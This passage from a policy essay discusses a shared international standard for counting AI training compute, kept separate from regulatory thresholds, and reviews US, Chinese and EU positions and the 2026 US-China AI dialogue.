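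Reasoning models weaken the link in another way, because part of their ability depends on computation after training. If Model M answers a question in 500 tokens, the answer takes 2.5 × 10¹⁴ operations. If it first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, the answer takes a hundred times as many and may be much better, but the training total stays the same. Use on a large scale also adds up quickly. A billion answers a day, at 10,000 tokens each, would take

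2 × (250 × 10⁹) × (10⁹ × 10,000) = 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP per day

In 12 days the model would use as many operations as its entire pre-training.

This is a serious objection to thresholds that treat a single number as a measure of danger, but a weaker one to agreeing on how to count. Epoch AI expected the next generation of models to use more training compute again, since reinforcement learning would soon reach the scale at which it, too, becomes expensive. A large total is therefore still a sign that a developer is attempting something ambitious, even if a small one is no longer much reassurance. The claim that DeepSeek needed less than a tenth of Meta's operations also depends on counting both correctly. If someone had used the wrong peak speed for DeepSeek's chips, Meta's total would have appeared less than six times as large as DeepSeek's. Governments need comparable figures to measure how fast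 training is becoming more efficient.

A convention could also cover the operations a model uses to answer questions, which are counted the same way as rollouts. They would need a separate account, because use continues for as long as the model is on the market and reveals more about a company's customers than about how it trained the model.

### A standard without a threshold

Two governments can agree on how to count training compute and still make their own laws, with different thresholds or none, just as members of the Metre Convention share units of measurement but legislate separately. Keeping definitions separate from laws addresses some objections to a joint standard better than others.

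Separating the counting rules from any limit on compute helps most with states' fear that accepting the rules means accepting limits. A government that agrees to a text with no maximum, no duty to report and no change to national law gives up nothing it might want to defend in a later negotiation. This would be easier to believe if metrologists wrote the text instead of arms-control officials. However, the separation doesn't guarantee that limits won't follow. Any government could use the rules in a law or an export control as soon as they were finished, and a treaty on limits would be easier to negotiate once they existed.

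The separation also gives delegations less reason to fight for rules that lower their own count, as long as nothing depends on the total. A delegation may not know which rule will suit its companies in three years, since a developer that trains at 16 bits today may have 4-bit chips by then. These are reasons to agree early, before anyone attaches penalties to the count. The advantage would shrink over time, because the rules need frequent revision and later delegations would know much better which changes helped them.

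A standard without a threshold could still create false confidence, because people can misread a figure whether or not a law refers to it. Compute is a weak measure of danger, but such a standard at least wouldn't depend on the claim that more operations mean more danger. Officials would, however, have less reason to spend time on it. Demand for better counts comes mainly from laws in Europe and the United States, and if their thresholds disappeared, the standard might be easy to agree on but of little interest to anyone outside research.

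Rival states could write common definitions and test them on public and invented models at low risk, provided that the text stays separate from any limit on compute. Exchanging companies' compute accounts is not low-risk, and inspecting data centres is even riskier. Supporters would harm the project by describing all three as low-risk.

### Positions in Washington, Beijing and Europe

American statements on international AI regulation are mixed. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, President Trump said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Frudd's *Bessent* (2026) reports that after the summit he said he and President Xi Jinping both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would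 work on them together. A voluntary counting standard would fit the second statement and arguably doesn't conflict with the first, since it regulates nothing. It is hard to predict whether the administration would agree. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks with China, has said that the United States must stay ahead in AI and that Chinese models are dangerous.

China's government speaks more favorably of international rules but cares who writes them. In September its foreign ministry called for the United Nations to have the central role in AI governance, according to Xinhua's Japanese service. On 16 November a journalist asked the ministry about an AI declaration that the United States had reportedly signed with nine other countries. Mao Ning, a ministry spokeswoman, replied that nobody should form closed and exclusive groups in this field, the Chinese business outlet Yicai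 (2026) reported. China would probably respond the same way to a standard written in the measurement network, which has ten mostly allied members and which China hasn't joined. The BIPM is a more promising place to write the standard because China belongs to it.

The European Commission's view is visible mainly in its own rules. The AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based, so American and Chinese developers that sell there already have to count training compute in a way the Commission will accept. The annex to the Commission's guidelines is the closest thing to a shared method that exists, and the Commission would naturally like other governments to start from it. Washington and Beijing might resist because the text is the Commission's, although a starting point that neither rival wrote also has advantages. *In Which Areas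 of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* has many authors who work in Britain or France, so expert interest in such cooperation is not confined to the two rivals.

American specialists expect little from the US and Chinese governments soon. Those interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought the talks might produce a way for the two countries to notify each other of incidents, but not technological cooperation or comprehensive rules. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, said the modest results of September's summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows, though he still saw value in dialogue for building confidence. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, pointed out that each country would first need its own system for making companies report serious incidents,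 and that the two would then have to agree on when to tell each other. A shared standard for counting compute would also require domestic rules first, and so far the United States has two state laws while China has no threshold.

### What the US-China dialogue has produced

The US-China dialogue began with Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed the following week that the two governments would hold formal talks on AI governance, the South China Morning Post (2026) reported. A first exchange took place in the United States in September, during trade consultations. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called it candid, in-depth and constructive. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng chaired the exchange, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News.

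Xi's state visit to Washington then produced a formal announcement. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts. The two governments established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, promised another exchange in or by November, and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The American text calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese text calls it the "AI Dialogue". This difference suggests that agreeing on technical terms, such as a word for rollouts, may also take time.

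Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, the Russian state news agency. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed, by Bessent's account, that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. The Chinese account included a general promise of more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, which found no major breakthrough.

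The two governments set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November. The results announced so far are a plan for an incident channel, a spoken understanding about military decisions and an intention to compare testing methods. Judging by the public statements, counting training compute has not been on the agenda. The closest topic is Bessent's exchange on testing before release, because a government that wants to test models early needs a way to choose which ones.
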